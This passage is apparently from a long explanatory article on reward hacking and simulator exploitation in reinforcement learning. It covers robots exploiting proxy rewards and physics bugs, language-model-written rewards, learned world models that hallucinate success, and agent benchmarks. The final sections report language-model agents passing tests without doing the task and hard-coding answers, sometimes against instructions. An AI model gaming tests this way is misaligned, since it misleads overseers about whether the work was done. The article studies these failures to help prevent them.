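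Neither score measured whether the whole body had left the ground. Measuring the height of the lowest block at each moment would rule out both tricks, because the tower's base and the fallen head would each keep the score near zero. This measure might well have other loopholes.

### Larger networks and sudden failures

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether reward hacking gets worse as agents become more capable. They used four simulations: motorway traffic in which the agent controls some of the cars, a city's pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards with known faults, trained agents on each proxy, and then scored them on the corresponding true reward. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural networks, which they varied by a factor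 of 100 to 10,000.

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Did it fall abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
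| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses medical risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic task, a car has to merge from a slip road, and the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, so its passengers never arrived, but the average speed was higher. For example, if merging would slow 19 motorway cars from 20 m/s to 16 m/s, the average for all 20 cars is 16 m/s when the car merges at that speed and 19 m/s when it stops.

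Other kinds of capability had similar effects. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward barely changed and the true reward fell. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it.

Choosing a proxy that correlates well with the true reward may not prevent hacking. All but one of the proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, and agents still hacked several of them. Pan and colleagues calculated each correlation from 30 runs of a single policy, which gives little evidence about a very different policy, such as one that parks the car. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one, but each of the three detectors scored below 60% on at least one task, where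 guessing would score 50%.

Some of the true rewards are open to dispute. In the insulin task, the true reward is the expected cost to a poor patient, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. Larger networks gave more insulin, which lowered the medical risk but raised the cost. Many doctors would call that better treatment. Some agents also exploited the simulator in a way nobody had planned. In Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded surviving without shooting, they triggered a bug that held the plane still at the start while the game kept running.

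### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Pan and colleagues deliberately put faults in their rewards, but commonly used benchmarks have similar ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Edinburgh and Anthropic, examines the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a benchmark for simulated humanoids. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the only raters, two of the researchers, judged all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, which is clearly not walking, yet both earned comparable rewards.

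*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes two failures that are harder to spot, both found while training a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall. In one, the robot crept forward when told to stand still. Its reward for matching a commanded speed of zero was exp(−v²/0.25), which is almost flat near its maximum, so drifting at 0.2 m/s still earned 85% of the full reward. Near zero, the lost reward grows with the square of the speed, while any benefit of drifting, such as easier balance, can grow in direct proportion to speed. When it does, the benefit exceeds the loss at low enough speeds. Bora added a penalty proportional to speed, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

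The second failure appeared after Bora removed a penalty on turning the waist because the penalty came from a configuration for a different kind of robot. The waist then stayed twisted at its 45-degree limit on every step. The policy with the twisted waist looked better than the corrected policy on every logged statistic. Its reward was 27.4, compared with 25.7, and the robot fell in 2.8% of cases, compared with 5.3%.

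Bora argues that the tests which decide when a robot moves on to harder training are also proxies. One such test averaged the error over all joints and the whole movement. The robot passed it every time with an average error of 0.06 to 0.07 radians, although the hip meant to lift a leg missed its target by about 1 radian. These results come from one simulated robot trained on one laptop, but an average can hide a large error in one joint in any setup.

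Researchers still plant flaws to test remedies. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a planted flaw in a simulated reaching task was hard to find by random movement, but a standard learning algorithm found it consistently once a target happened to appear in the right area. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reuses Pan and colleagues' simulations to test a method that corrects the proxy reward using preferences between runs. Because enough expert judgements would have cost too much, the researchers generated the preferences from the true reward, which a designer who needed the repair would not have.

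### Reward terms that make up for the simulator

Engineers often use the reward to compensate for things the simulator leaves out. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, list the terms of a typical reward that engineers wrote by hand for the Go1, a small four-legged robot. At each step the robot earns the sum of twelve terms:

| Term | Score per step | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.02 × exp(−(speed − target)²/0.25) | The task |
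| Turning speed | 0.01 × exp(−(turning speed − target)²/0.25) | The task |
| Bouncing | −0.04 × (vertical speed)² | A normal gait |
| Rocking | −0.001 × (roll and pitch speed)² | A normal gait |
| Body height | −0.6 × (height − target)² | A normal gait |
| Body tilt | −0.1 × (tilt)² | A normal gait |
| Steps | 0.02 × time each foot spent in the air, paid on landing | A normal gait |
| Collisions | −0.02 for a collision | Damage |
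| Joint limits | −0.2 × distance beyond the limits | Damage |
| Torque | −0.000002 × (torque)², summed over the motors | Heat and battery use |
| Joint acceleration | −0.000000005 × (acceleration)² | Wear |
| Jerky commands | −0.0002 × (change in action)² | Motor lag and wear |

The last column is an interpretation, based on whether a designer would still want the term if the simulator were perfect. The two speed terms would stay. The gait terms are mixed, because keeping the body level helps the robot carry a camera but also steers training away from odd ways of moving. The last five terms mostly stand in for consequences that the simulator leaves out. For example, a simple simulated motor can deliver full torque all day without overheating. If it did overheat and cut out, the robot would slow down and lose speed points even without a torque penalty, and the designer could reduce the penalty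 to the value of the battery charge used. In the notation of the first section, these terms change the reward R to make up for errors in the visit count F.

The torque penalty is a rough correction. Suppose each of the Go1's 12 motors applies 10 newton-metres. The penalty is then 0.0024 a step, against a maximum reward of 0.03 for perfect speed and turning. Doubling the torque raises the penalty to 0.0096. The extra 0.0072 is as much as the robot would lose by running about 0.33 m/s too slowly. If doubling the torque would close a smaller gap than that, the policy will run slowly instead. In a real motor, extra torque does little harm until the motor gets too hot, and then it may stop altogether. A smooth penalty can therefore discourage harmless torque and still allow harmful torque when the speed reward is large enough.

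A rule for ending episodes can also substitute for a missing reward term. Episodes with simulated humanoids usually end when the torso drops below a certain height. Dharna and colleagues report that when researchers removed this rule while searching for varied ways of walking, the humanoid immediately fell over and glided along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet barely touching the ground.

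According to Booth, Knox and colleagues, experts choose a reward's terms and weights by ad hoc trial and error. They train a policy, watch it in simulation and adjust the reward. If the simulated floor has too much grip, a gait that would slip on a real floor looks fine and nobody sees a reason to penalise it, so the finished reward is fitted to the simulated floor. Sometimes designers explicitly adjust for a simulator error. For a robot hand that rotates a cube, Ma and colleagues limited the requested speed to about 0.25 radians per second because inaccuracies in the simulator produced extreme readings of the cube's speed. Without the limit, a policy could have earned reward by provoking false readings.

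An agent could exploit simulator flaws even if its reward were perfect. If two simulated walks were otherwise equally good, the one that gained speed from a contact error, as the vibrating soft robots did, would score higher.

### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023 researchers have handed much of this trial and error to language models. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal. Their system, Eureka, automates the process with GPT-4:

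1. The model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. Eureka trains a policy on each one in simulation and scores it with a separate *fitness function*, a measure of success at the task.
3. It returns the best reward to the model, with its score and a record of how the value of each term changed during training.
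4. The model writes 16 revised versions, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.

Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times for each task, for up to 400 training runs per task. The record in step 3 helps the model find reward terms that are too weak or that training cannot improve. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot. This result doesn't show whether the rewards would work as well on real robots, because Eureka measured fitness in the simulator too.

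DrEureka, the successor to Eureka, was tested on a real Go1 with a target speed of 2 m/s. In one comparison, the model received either the task alone or the task plus a safety instruction. Neither version used randomised physics.

| Instruction to the language model | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.83 m/s | 0.0 m/s |
| Task and safety | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

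Without the safety instruction, the simulated robot ran with three feet and a hip dragging on the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line. This behaviour fails both tests from the first section, because the designers wouldn't have wanted that gait even if it had worked, and the real robot did not move as the simulated one did.

The reward that produced the dragging gait, written without the safety instruction, combined forward speed with penalties for jerky actions and body rotation. It had no term for height, so it did not penalize a low body. With the safety instruction, the model wrote a reward that multiplied scores for speed, height, level posture, joint limits and smoothness. Because the scores are multiplied, a low score on any one of them reduces the whole reward. If the body is 10 cm too low, the reward falls to exp(−5 × 0.1), or 61%, of what it would otherwise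 be.

The instruction specified a torso height of 0.34 metres, a level body, and smooth leg movements away from the joint limits. People therefore still supplied much of the knowledge about what works on a real robot, but in words instead of formulas.

A reward can also make an agent too cautious. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) includes a humanoid reward function, written by Claude, that rewards speed only when the robot is upright and facing the right way, and subtracts 8 points when an episode ends early. Standing still in a good posture can earn up to 2.3 points per timestep, so an untrained robot has little incentive to risk moving forward. The researchers suggest that this design weakens the signal the robot needs to discover walking. Multiplying speed by posture can't be the whole explanation, since DrEureka's successful reward did that too. The large penalties and the reward for standing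 probably matter as well.

*MAPL* (2026), a paper on legged robots, notes that model-written rewards still need repeated revision and substantial manual tuning on complex tasks. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent tuned reward terms from published code for a four-legged robot instead of writing a reward from scratch. Such terms have already worked somewhere, but a term copied from another robot may compensate for a fault that the new simulator doesn't have.

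### Choosing rewards by their simulated results

Eureka keeps the reward whose policy gets the best score in simulation. For running, DrEureka's fitness function is exp(−(speed − 2)²/0.25), summed over the episode. At the average speeds in the table above, the dragging gait scores about 0.89 per step and the safer gait about 0.70. A loop choosing between these two rewards on this basis would keep the one that made the real robot fall.

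Ma and colleagues explain in DrEureka that the search favours rewards without safety terms because a robot can often score higher in simulation by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally. Their safety instruction changes the rewards that the model proposes, but the search still selects among them by the robot's speed in simulation. More rounds of search could therefore favour rewards that satisfy the instruction only weakly.

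A better measure of success would help with the problems caused by the reward. The Edinburgh and Anthropic researchers compared six published reward-writing methods and two of their own. On HumanoidBench and on Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks, none consistently produced policies that both succeeded and moved naturally. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

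Some newer systems use a vision-language model to assess video of the trained policy. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that one of these, the Reward Design Agent, scored 0.70 for following instructions on HumanoidBench, against 0.47 for a version of Eureka that used only numbers. GPT-4.1 was the judge, so the comparison partly relies on the kind of visual assessment it is meant to support. Visual assessment becomes unreliable on some tasks. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's judgements of whether a task was complete had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple arm tasks, but only 0.36 on care tasks, where success can depend on contact forces that a video doesn't show.

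The camera's viewpoint can also mislead a judge. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people watched a simulated robot hand and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp an object. The agent learned to put the hand in front of the object as the camera saw it, which looked like a grasp although the hand held nothing. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth. But even a clear video of a simulation shows only simulated physics, so a judge can see a hip dragging along the floor but not how a real floor would respond.

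DrEureka's last stage trained 16 policies, each with different ranges of randomised physics. This made them hard to rank in simulation, so Ma and colleagues ran all 16 on the real Go1 robot to choose the final one. The best reached 1.83 m/s and the average was 1.66 m/s, compared with 1.32 m/s for the policy trained with the human-designed reward and randomisation.

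## Errors in learned simulators

Programmers struggle to write physics rules for folding a T-shirt or pulling the tab on a drinks can. A learned simulator doesn't need such rules because its neural network learns from recordings what follows each action. But its predictions may violate even simple facts, such as that a box stays where it is until something moves it.

### From recordings to imagined rollouts

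Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, describe a typical current model, which largely follows an earlier design called Dreamer 4. Their dataset holds 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks and games, with the action and reward for every frame. The model has four parts:

- An encoder compresses each frame from about 150,000 pixel values to a code of 4,096 numbers.
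- A dynamics network predicts the next code from the recent codes and the agent's action.
- A decoder turns a code back into a picture.
- A reward head, a small network attached to the dynamics network, predicts the reward.

The dynamics network learns from real sequences of frames. Once a policy acts in the model, no more real frames arrive, so the program feeds each prediction back in as input for the next one. The result is an imagined rollout, which reinforcement learning uses like a rollout from any other simulator.

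With a physics engine, the designer writes the reward separately, and the code can check whether the robot has lifted a box by reading the box's exact height. A model that works on video doesn't store object positions, so the reward usually has to be predicted too. Some models also predict whether an attempt will succeed or whether the episode is over. The reward R and the visit count F in the formula from the first section then both depend on the same network and recordings, so one gap in the data can make both wrong. Hallucinated frames can also bias the reward signal, as *HaWMPO* (2026) points out.

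### Where the predictions go wrong

Small errors grow because each prediction is the input to the next. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a proof of how fast they can grow. Suppose that every single-step prediction is off by at most ε, and that the real system multiplies the difference between two states by at most L in one step. For a fixed sequence of actions, the imagined state after k steps differs from the real one by at most

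ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

With ε = 1 mm and k = 50, the error never reaches 1 cm if L is 0.9, as it might be for a marble settling in a bowl. If L is 1, the error can reach 5 cm. If L is 1.1, as it might be for a pole tipping over, it can reach 1.16 m. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found the same dependence in simulated and real-world data, where the system's dynamics affected the size and shape of the error more than any other factor.

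The bound requires ε to hold in every state that the rollout visits, and training tends to break this requirement. *WoVR* (2026) notes that optimisation shifts the new policy's actions away from those of the earlier policies in the recordings. Hansen and Wang found that errors concentrate in rarely recorded states. In an unfamiliar maze, a model may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze from its training data. In Pong, the ball may teleport back into play after a point. A model may also ignore the agent's actions and continue the video in a way that was common in the recordings. Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of missing data. That fits their results, but the bound shows that small errors in familiar states can also make a long rollout go wrong.

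Training data often lacks failed attempts, because people record robots mostly to teach them tasks and so mostly record successes. *MiraBench* (2026), a test of robot world models, includes an attempt in which the robot failed to lift a milk carton. The video model Wan2.2 generated a successful lift, even though its instructions described a failed one.

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias. The researchers altered successful recordings, for instance by making the gripper let go early, and ran the altered actions in the LIBERO benchmark to see which ones failed. They then tested Cosmos Policy, a released model that predicts a value for each sequence of actions, and treated a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. On one set of tasks, the model gave 79% of 484 failures a value above 0.5, and on average it valued a successful sequence only 0.002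 higher than its failing counterpart. On another set, it gave values above 0.5 to just 2.5% of failures, but also to only 0.3% of successes. On either set, these values would have given a planner little help in choosing actions that work.

Adding failures to the recordings may not be enough. Xu and colleagues point out that if each starting situation appears with only one action, a network can fit the data without learning what a different action would have done. Recordings of successes alone do not always produce the bias, however. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) shows a model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations generating realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target. These are selected examples, and the model may have learned about failures in its earlier training.

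### The imagined game without fireballs

The classic case of a policy exploiting a learned simulator comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*. They used a scenario from the game VizDoom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player dodges left or right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average of 750 counts as solving the task. They trained an agent for it without letting the agent practise in the game:

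1. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play.
2. One network learned to compress each frame to 64 numbers.
3. A second network, which has an internal memory, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die.
4. An evolutionary algorithm trained a very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable weights, to survive as long as possible in the second network's predictions.
5. They tested the controller in the real game.

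In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some rollouts, kept the imagined monsters from shooting any fireballs. When a fireball did start to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Moving in these ways does not stop fireballs in the real game.

The score is survival time, so the death prediction acts as the reward, and an error in it could help a policy as much as a missing fireball. The program ended a rollout only when the network predicted a chance of death above 50%. A policy that held the predicted chance at 40% would never die in the simulator, although a real 40% risk at every step would kill it within ten steps more than 99% of the time. Ha and Schmidhuber chose the cutoff because it was more stable than deciding each death at random, and they do not report a policy that exploited it.

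The controller also had access to the second network's memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player all the internal states of the game engine instead of only the picture on the screen. The memory supplied 1,024 of the controller's 1,088 inputs, and the compressed picture supplied the other 64. The memory helps determine what the network predicts next, including whether a fireball appears, and the controller's actions change the memory. Evolution could therefore favour weights that steered the memory away from fireballs. Hiding the memory would make this harder, but the memory also helps with legitimate play. Controllers trained in a real car-racing game, rather than a learned simulation of it, scored an average of 906 with the memory and 632 without it.

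To remedy this, they made the imagined game more random. For each of the 64 numbers, the second network outputs a mixture of five bell curves rather than a single prediction. The mixture can represent distinct possibilities, such as a monster that shoots and a monster that waits, and the program draws the next frame from it at random. A setting called *temperature*, written τ, controls how random the draw is. The program raises the weight of each possibility to the power 1/τ and rescales the weights to add up to one. A higher temperature makes the weights more equal and also widens the curves.

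Suppose the network gives a shot a weight of 10% and no shot 90%. At τ = 1 the chance of a shot stays at 10%. At τ = 0.5 it falls to about 1%, and at τ = 0.1 to less than one in a billion. At τ = 1.3 it rises to 16%. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
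| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best on public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller survived almost to the limit in the imagined game but did slightly worse than random play in the real one. At τ = 0.1 the monsters never shot, whatever the controller did, so it scored well without learning to dodge or finding a clever exploit. At τ = 1 the imagined score still overstated the real one by about 280 steps. At τ = 1.15 the imagined game was harder than the real game, and the real score was the highest of the five temperatures. At τ = 1.30 the real score was lower, though it varied less from one rollout to the next.

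The best temperature could be found only by comparing scores in the real game, so the method still requires real tests. Temperature mostly changes how often the network generates outcomes it can already produce, so it can't be relied on to supply an event that the recordings never contained. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the trained policy acts in the real environment, the results are added to the recordings, and both the model and the policy are trained again. They did not need this loop for the fireball game.

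### A box that teleported into a robot's hand

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues ran a loop of this kind on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. The "global" model, a 1.4-billion-parameter network, generates the imagined video. A much smaller "local" model estimates how a slight change in the robot's actions would change the reward, which takes far less computation than calculating this through the large network. The global model first learned from 16.5 hours of unstructured play on the real robot. Its reward head learned from human labels to recognise frames that looked like the task.

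Policies trained in this model exploited it. In one imagined rollout, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed well away from the box and pulled it closer with what the paper calls an "invisible force". In the first rollout, the dynamics were wrong but the reward head was arguably right, since the imagined robot did end up holding the box. A plausible reason for the error is that a hand in a lifting pose was usually holding the box in the recordings, so the network predicted the same here.

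When Sims found a collision bug in his physics engine, he could patch the code. A neural network has no faulty line to rewrite. Amigo and colleagues instead ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, where the tricks failed, and recorded what happened. They then fine-tuned the model on the original play and all the new recordings, with a fresh reward head. They did this seven times:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
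|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of data added | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The new recordings came to 4.4 hours, about a fifth of the final dataset. In the paper's before-and-after rollouts, the patched model no longer produced either trick. The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 attempts on the real robot, without further training on it. A policy that imitated demonstrations succeeded in 7 of 10, so the difference means little. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, succeeded in 1 of 10 after training in the same global model, and a policy trained in the small local model succeeded in none.

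Amigo and colleagues do not give a real-world success rate for the policies before patching, so it is unclear how much the seven rounds contributed to the 8 out of 10 success rate. The paper also does not show whether an eighth round would have found another exploit.

The same project also had a faulty reward. A four-legged robot had to push a cube into a football goal, and the reward head gave 10 points for frames with the cube in the goal and 1 for other frames that looked like the task. In 64-step episodes, PPO learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly to collect the 1-point rewards. A real robot could do this too, so more accurate dynamics would not have helped. After the researchers doubled the length of PPO's episodes, its policy got the cube into the goal in 4 of 10 real attempts. Their own algorithm, which had also worked with the shorter episodes, succeeded in 9 of 10.

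### Exploiting policies that still worked

A policy that exploits its simulator can still be useful on a real robot. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared video models trained on different recordings of a robot arm. Usually, such recordings show a person demonstrating tasks. For PlayWorld, an AI model proposed tasks based on the scene, and the robot attempted them unattended for up to eight hours at a time, with many slips and missed grasps. When each model had six hours of recordings, the one trained on these unattended attempts predicted missed grasps clearly better, with an image-difference score of 0.066 against 0.080 (lower is better), but predicted successes hardly any better, at 0.082 against 0.084. The most common mistake in the comparison models was what Yin and colleagues call "hallucinated success".

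They then fine-tuned policies inside the models. The reward at each step was the change in a learned estimate p of how far the task had progressed:

r_t = p(s_{t+1}) − p(s_t)

Without discounting, a policy earns no net reward by going back and forth, as with potential-based shaping. But if the video model shows a failed grasp as a success, the policy gets the full reward for it.

Fine-tuning in the PlayWorld model improved real success rates by up to 65%. In the model trained on demonstrations, the gains were smaller and training became unstable as the policy exploited failures that the model had misidentified. In several runs with the comparison models, the policy partly collapsed into actions that were useless or nonsensical in reality but earned high reward in the model. Many of these policies still transferred well to the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that the policies had also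 learned something useful, and that they took the nonsensical actions in situations that never arose in reality.

The starting point may also matter. These policies had already learned their tasks from five to ten demonstrations. Fine-tuning left them frozen and changed only the random noise from which they generated actions, which probably kept the actions close to sensible ones. The G1's policy learned from scratch, without demonstrations.

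Prolonged fine-tuning did more harm, because policies gradually specialised in attempts that succeeded only in the model. A small error in predicted depth or contact can make a grasp hold in the model when it would slip in reality. The policies' results in the model improved while their real success rate fell, so Yin and colleagues recommend using real trials to decide when to stop fine-tuning. They also found that random variation in the model's predictions made policies more robust, much as a higher temperature had helped in the fireball game. They give no counts for these observations, so it is unknown how often a policy that exploits the model still works on a real robot.

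### Video models trained against a reward

Developers also train the video model itself with reinforcement learning. The model generates a clip of a robot carrying out an instruction, a separate reward model scores the clip, and training makes high-scoring clips more likely. The video model is the policy in this setup, so it can hack its reward. If the reward favours clips that hide failures, training also makes the video model a worse simulator for any robot policy that later trains in it.

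Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained video models against two general-purpose reward models, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. They found that four kinds of clip scored higher than they should have. In some, blur, shadows or an obstruction hid physical mistakes. In others, the robot barely moved, so little could go wrong. Some clips had simplified backgrounds, and some roughly matched the instruction but broke the laws of physics. One clip, which was supposed to show two robot arms moving a red can and a silver can apart, scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality although something in the picture hid the defects.

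This is weaker evidence of reward hacking than the boat circling in CoastRunners. The rewards mostly fluctuated within a narrow range during training, so it is unclear whether the video models were learning to raise them. Some of the supposedly high scores were also middling. One clip with little movement, for example, scored 2.76 out of 5 for matching the instruction. The examples are better evidence that the reward models overrate bad clips than that training pushes the video models to produce them.

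Li and colleagues also collected 60 clips in which the task failed or the outcome was impossible to see. Both reward models gave every clip a positive score. Because the training method compares clips made for the same instruction, a failed clip with a low positive score would still become less likely if the others scored higher. The results of a broader test are more worrying: an AI judge considered VideoAlign's scores reasonable for only 19% of 180 clips, and UnifiedReward-Flex's for 23%.

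Their replacement is a reward agent, a program built around an AI model that can interpret images. The model first describes the clip without access to the instruction, which makes it less likely to report what was supposed to happen. It separately lists what the instruction requires and then checks the clip against the list. The program turns the model's judgements into grades for the task (T), the physics (P) and the image (V), each at most 1, and combines them as

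(0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V) × (0.5 + 0.5P)

A clear and physically plausible clip of a robot doing nothing has T = 0 and P = V = 1, so this formula alone would give it 0.30. A final rule therefore sets the reward to zero if the evidence shows that the task failed, or if something essential is not visible in the clip. The rule reduced the number of bad clips to which the agent gave a positive reward from 48 of 60 to zero, and from 51 to 3 when the agent used a different AI model.

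These results probably overstate how well the agent performs, because Li and colleagues developed it on the same 180 clips, an automatic system labeled the bad ones, and the judge was the same AI model that the best version of the agent used. Training with the new reward raised three video models' scores on a robotics benchmark's task questions by 0.8 to 3.1 points out of 100. The researchers did not run a matched comparison with the older rewards or test whether the improved video models lead to better robot control.

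## Simulated software, tools and users for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to other software. The model writes a command, and a program runs it and returns the output as text, which the model reads before writing the next command. Developers train and test these agents in purpose-built environments. For a coding agent, the environment is usually a copy of a project's code, with automated tests that check whether the agent's changes work. For a customer-service agent, it may contain *mock tools*, such as a booking system with invented flights, and a simulated user, a second language model playing the customer.

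The formula from the first section still applies. The state consists of the files, the database and the conversation so far. The operating system, the mock tools and the simulated user determine what follows each action, so they form the transition model. The reward comes from the tests or from a check of the final database.

The questions about intent and fidelity help trace most of the faults in these environments to either the reward or the simulator. If an agent writes a program that gives correct answers only for the inputs in the tests, the reward is at fault, because the program would run the same way on a customer's computer but no customer would want it. A mock booking system that puts a passenger on a full flight is a fault in the simulator, since a real airline's system would refuse, even though the passenger would be content. The simulator is also at fault when a simulated customer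 accepts an excuse that a real one would dispute.

An answer left in the environment is harder to classify. A real company's servers may or may not hold a finished solution to the task, so whether the simulation is faithful depends on the workplace it represents. Whether using the answer counts as intended behavior depends on the purpose of the exercise, as with the Q\*bert loophole. An employer might be glad that an agent found existing code, but an examiner would not.

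### Tests that check too little

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) includes an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work at a command line. The auditors told three frontier models to look for ways of passing without doing the task. Although the models could not see the test code, they found a way in 409 environments, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a popular benchmark for new models, they found one in 47 of 89. The audit recorded 3,632 exploits. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a dataset with the same number of exploits, lists 331 environments, which would be 18% of the 1,860.

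These figures measure how many tests an agent can fool, not how often agents do so unprompted. They still matter for training, because a weak test rewards an exploit whether or not anyone asked for it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the non-profit research institute MIRI, reports that current agents hard-code answers to the tests that check their work, sometimes against instructions.

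Fixing exploits helps, but it rarely removes them all. The auditors often found several exploits in one task, so closing one could leave others open, much as Sims's creatures found new tricks after each patch. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents multi-step tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%, and hardening the environment cut exploits by almost 88%. Models with exploit rates near zero cheated more often on more difficult versions of the tasks.

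### Simulated customers and real ones

τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, gives a simulated customer a goal, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent talks to the customer, looks things up and changes a mock database, all under the company's rules. At the end a program compares the database with the expected result and awards a pass or a fail.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer with the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The models were more cooperative than the people and behaved more alike. They tended to give all their details at the start and seldom seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people pushed back. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that makes agents' success rates higher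 than they would be with real customers.

To measure the difference, they took the frequency of each behaviour among simulated customers, M, and among people, H, and calculated

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

If people showed annoyance in 20% of conversations and a model did so in 5%, the model's score for annoyance would be 40. The overall score combines the averages of such scores within four kinds of behaviour with two further scores, for task outcomes and for ratings of the agent. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. For communication style, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored only 45.1 and people scored 87.4. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

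A second study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), found that simulated users were an "easy mode" on only some tasks. It used 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three for each success rate the agent had achieved over five simulated runs (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). On the tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with 39.0% of American participants. On the tasks where it had failed every simulated run, it succeeded with 30.8%.

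Part of that second gap comes from how they chose the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task fails five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and if it later succeeds, the simulation seems to have underestimated it. Across the whole sample, the simulated success rate was 50% by design and the rate with Americans was 45.2%. The average difference was therefore small, but it varied considerably between people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Changing only the model that played the customer also moved the agent's score on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

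Both studies tested agents that were already trained, so neither shows an agent learning to take advantage of a lenient simulated customer. There is little evidence for that kind of exploitation. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between the behavior of real users and that of 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks, and cites earlier work in which assistants trained with simulated users struggled with the variety of real ones. That is closer to an ordinary transfer failure, in which an agent handles an annoyed customer badly because it never met one in training.

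Exploitation seems most likely where the simulated customer also grades the conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 18% of the scale overall and by 55% for how human it seemed. If every conversation were overrated by the same amount, the ranking of policies would not change. An agent could exploit the overrating only if some behaviour, perhaps a confident tone, raised its rating more than it should, and the averages do not show whether any did. The pass-or-fail check is also flawed, because its results had little relation to how people judged the service.

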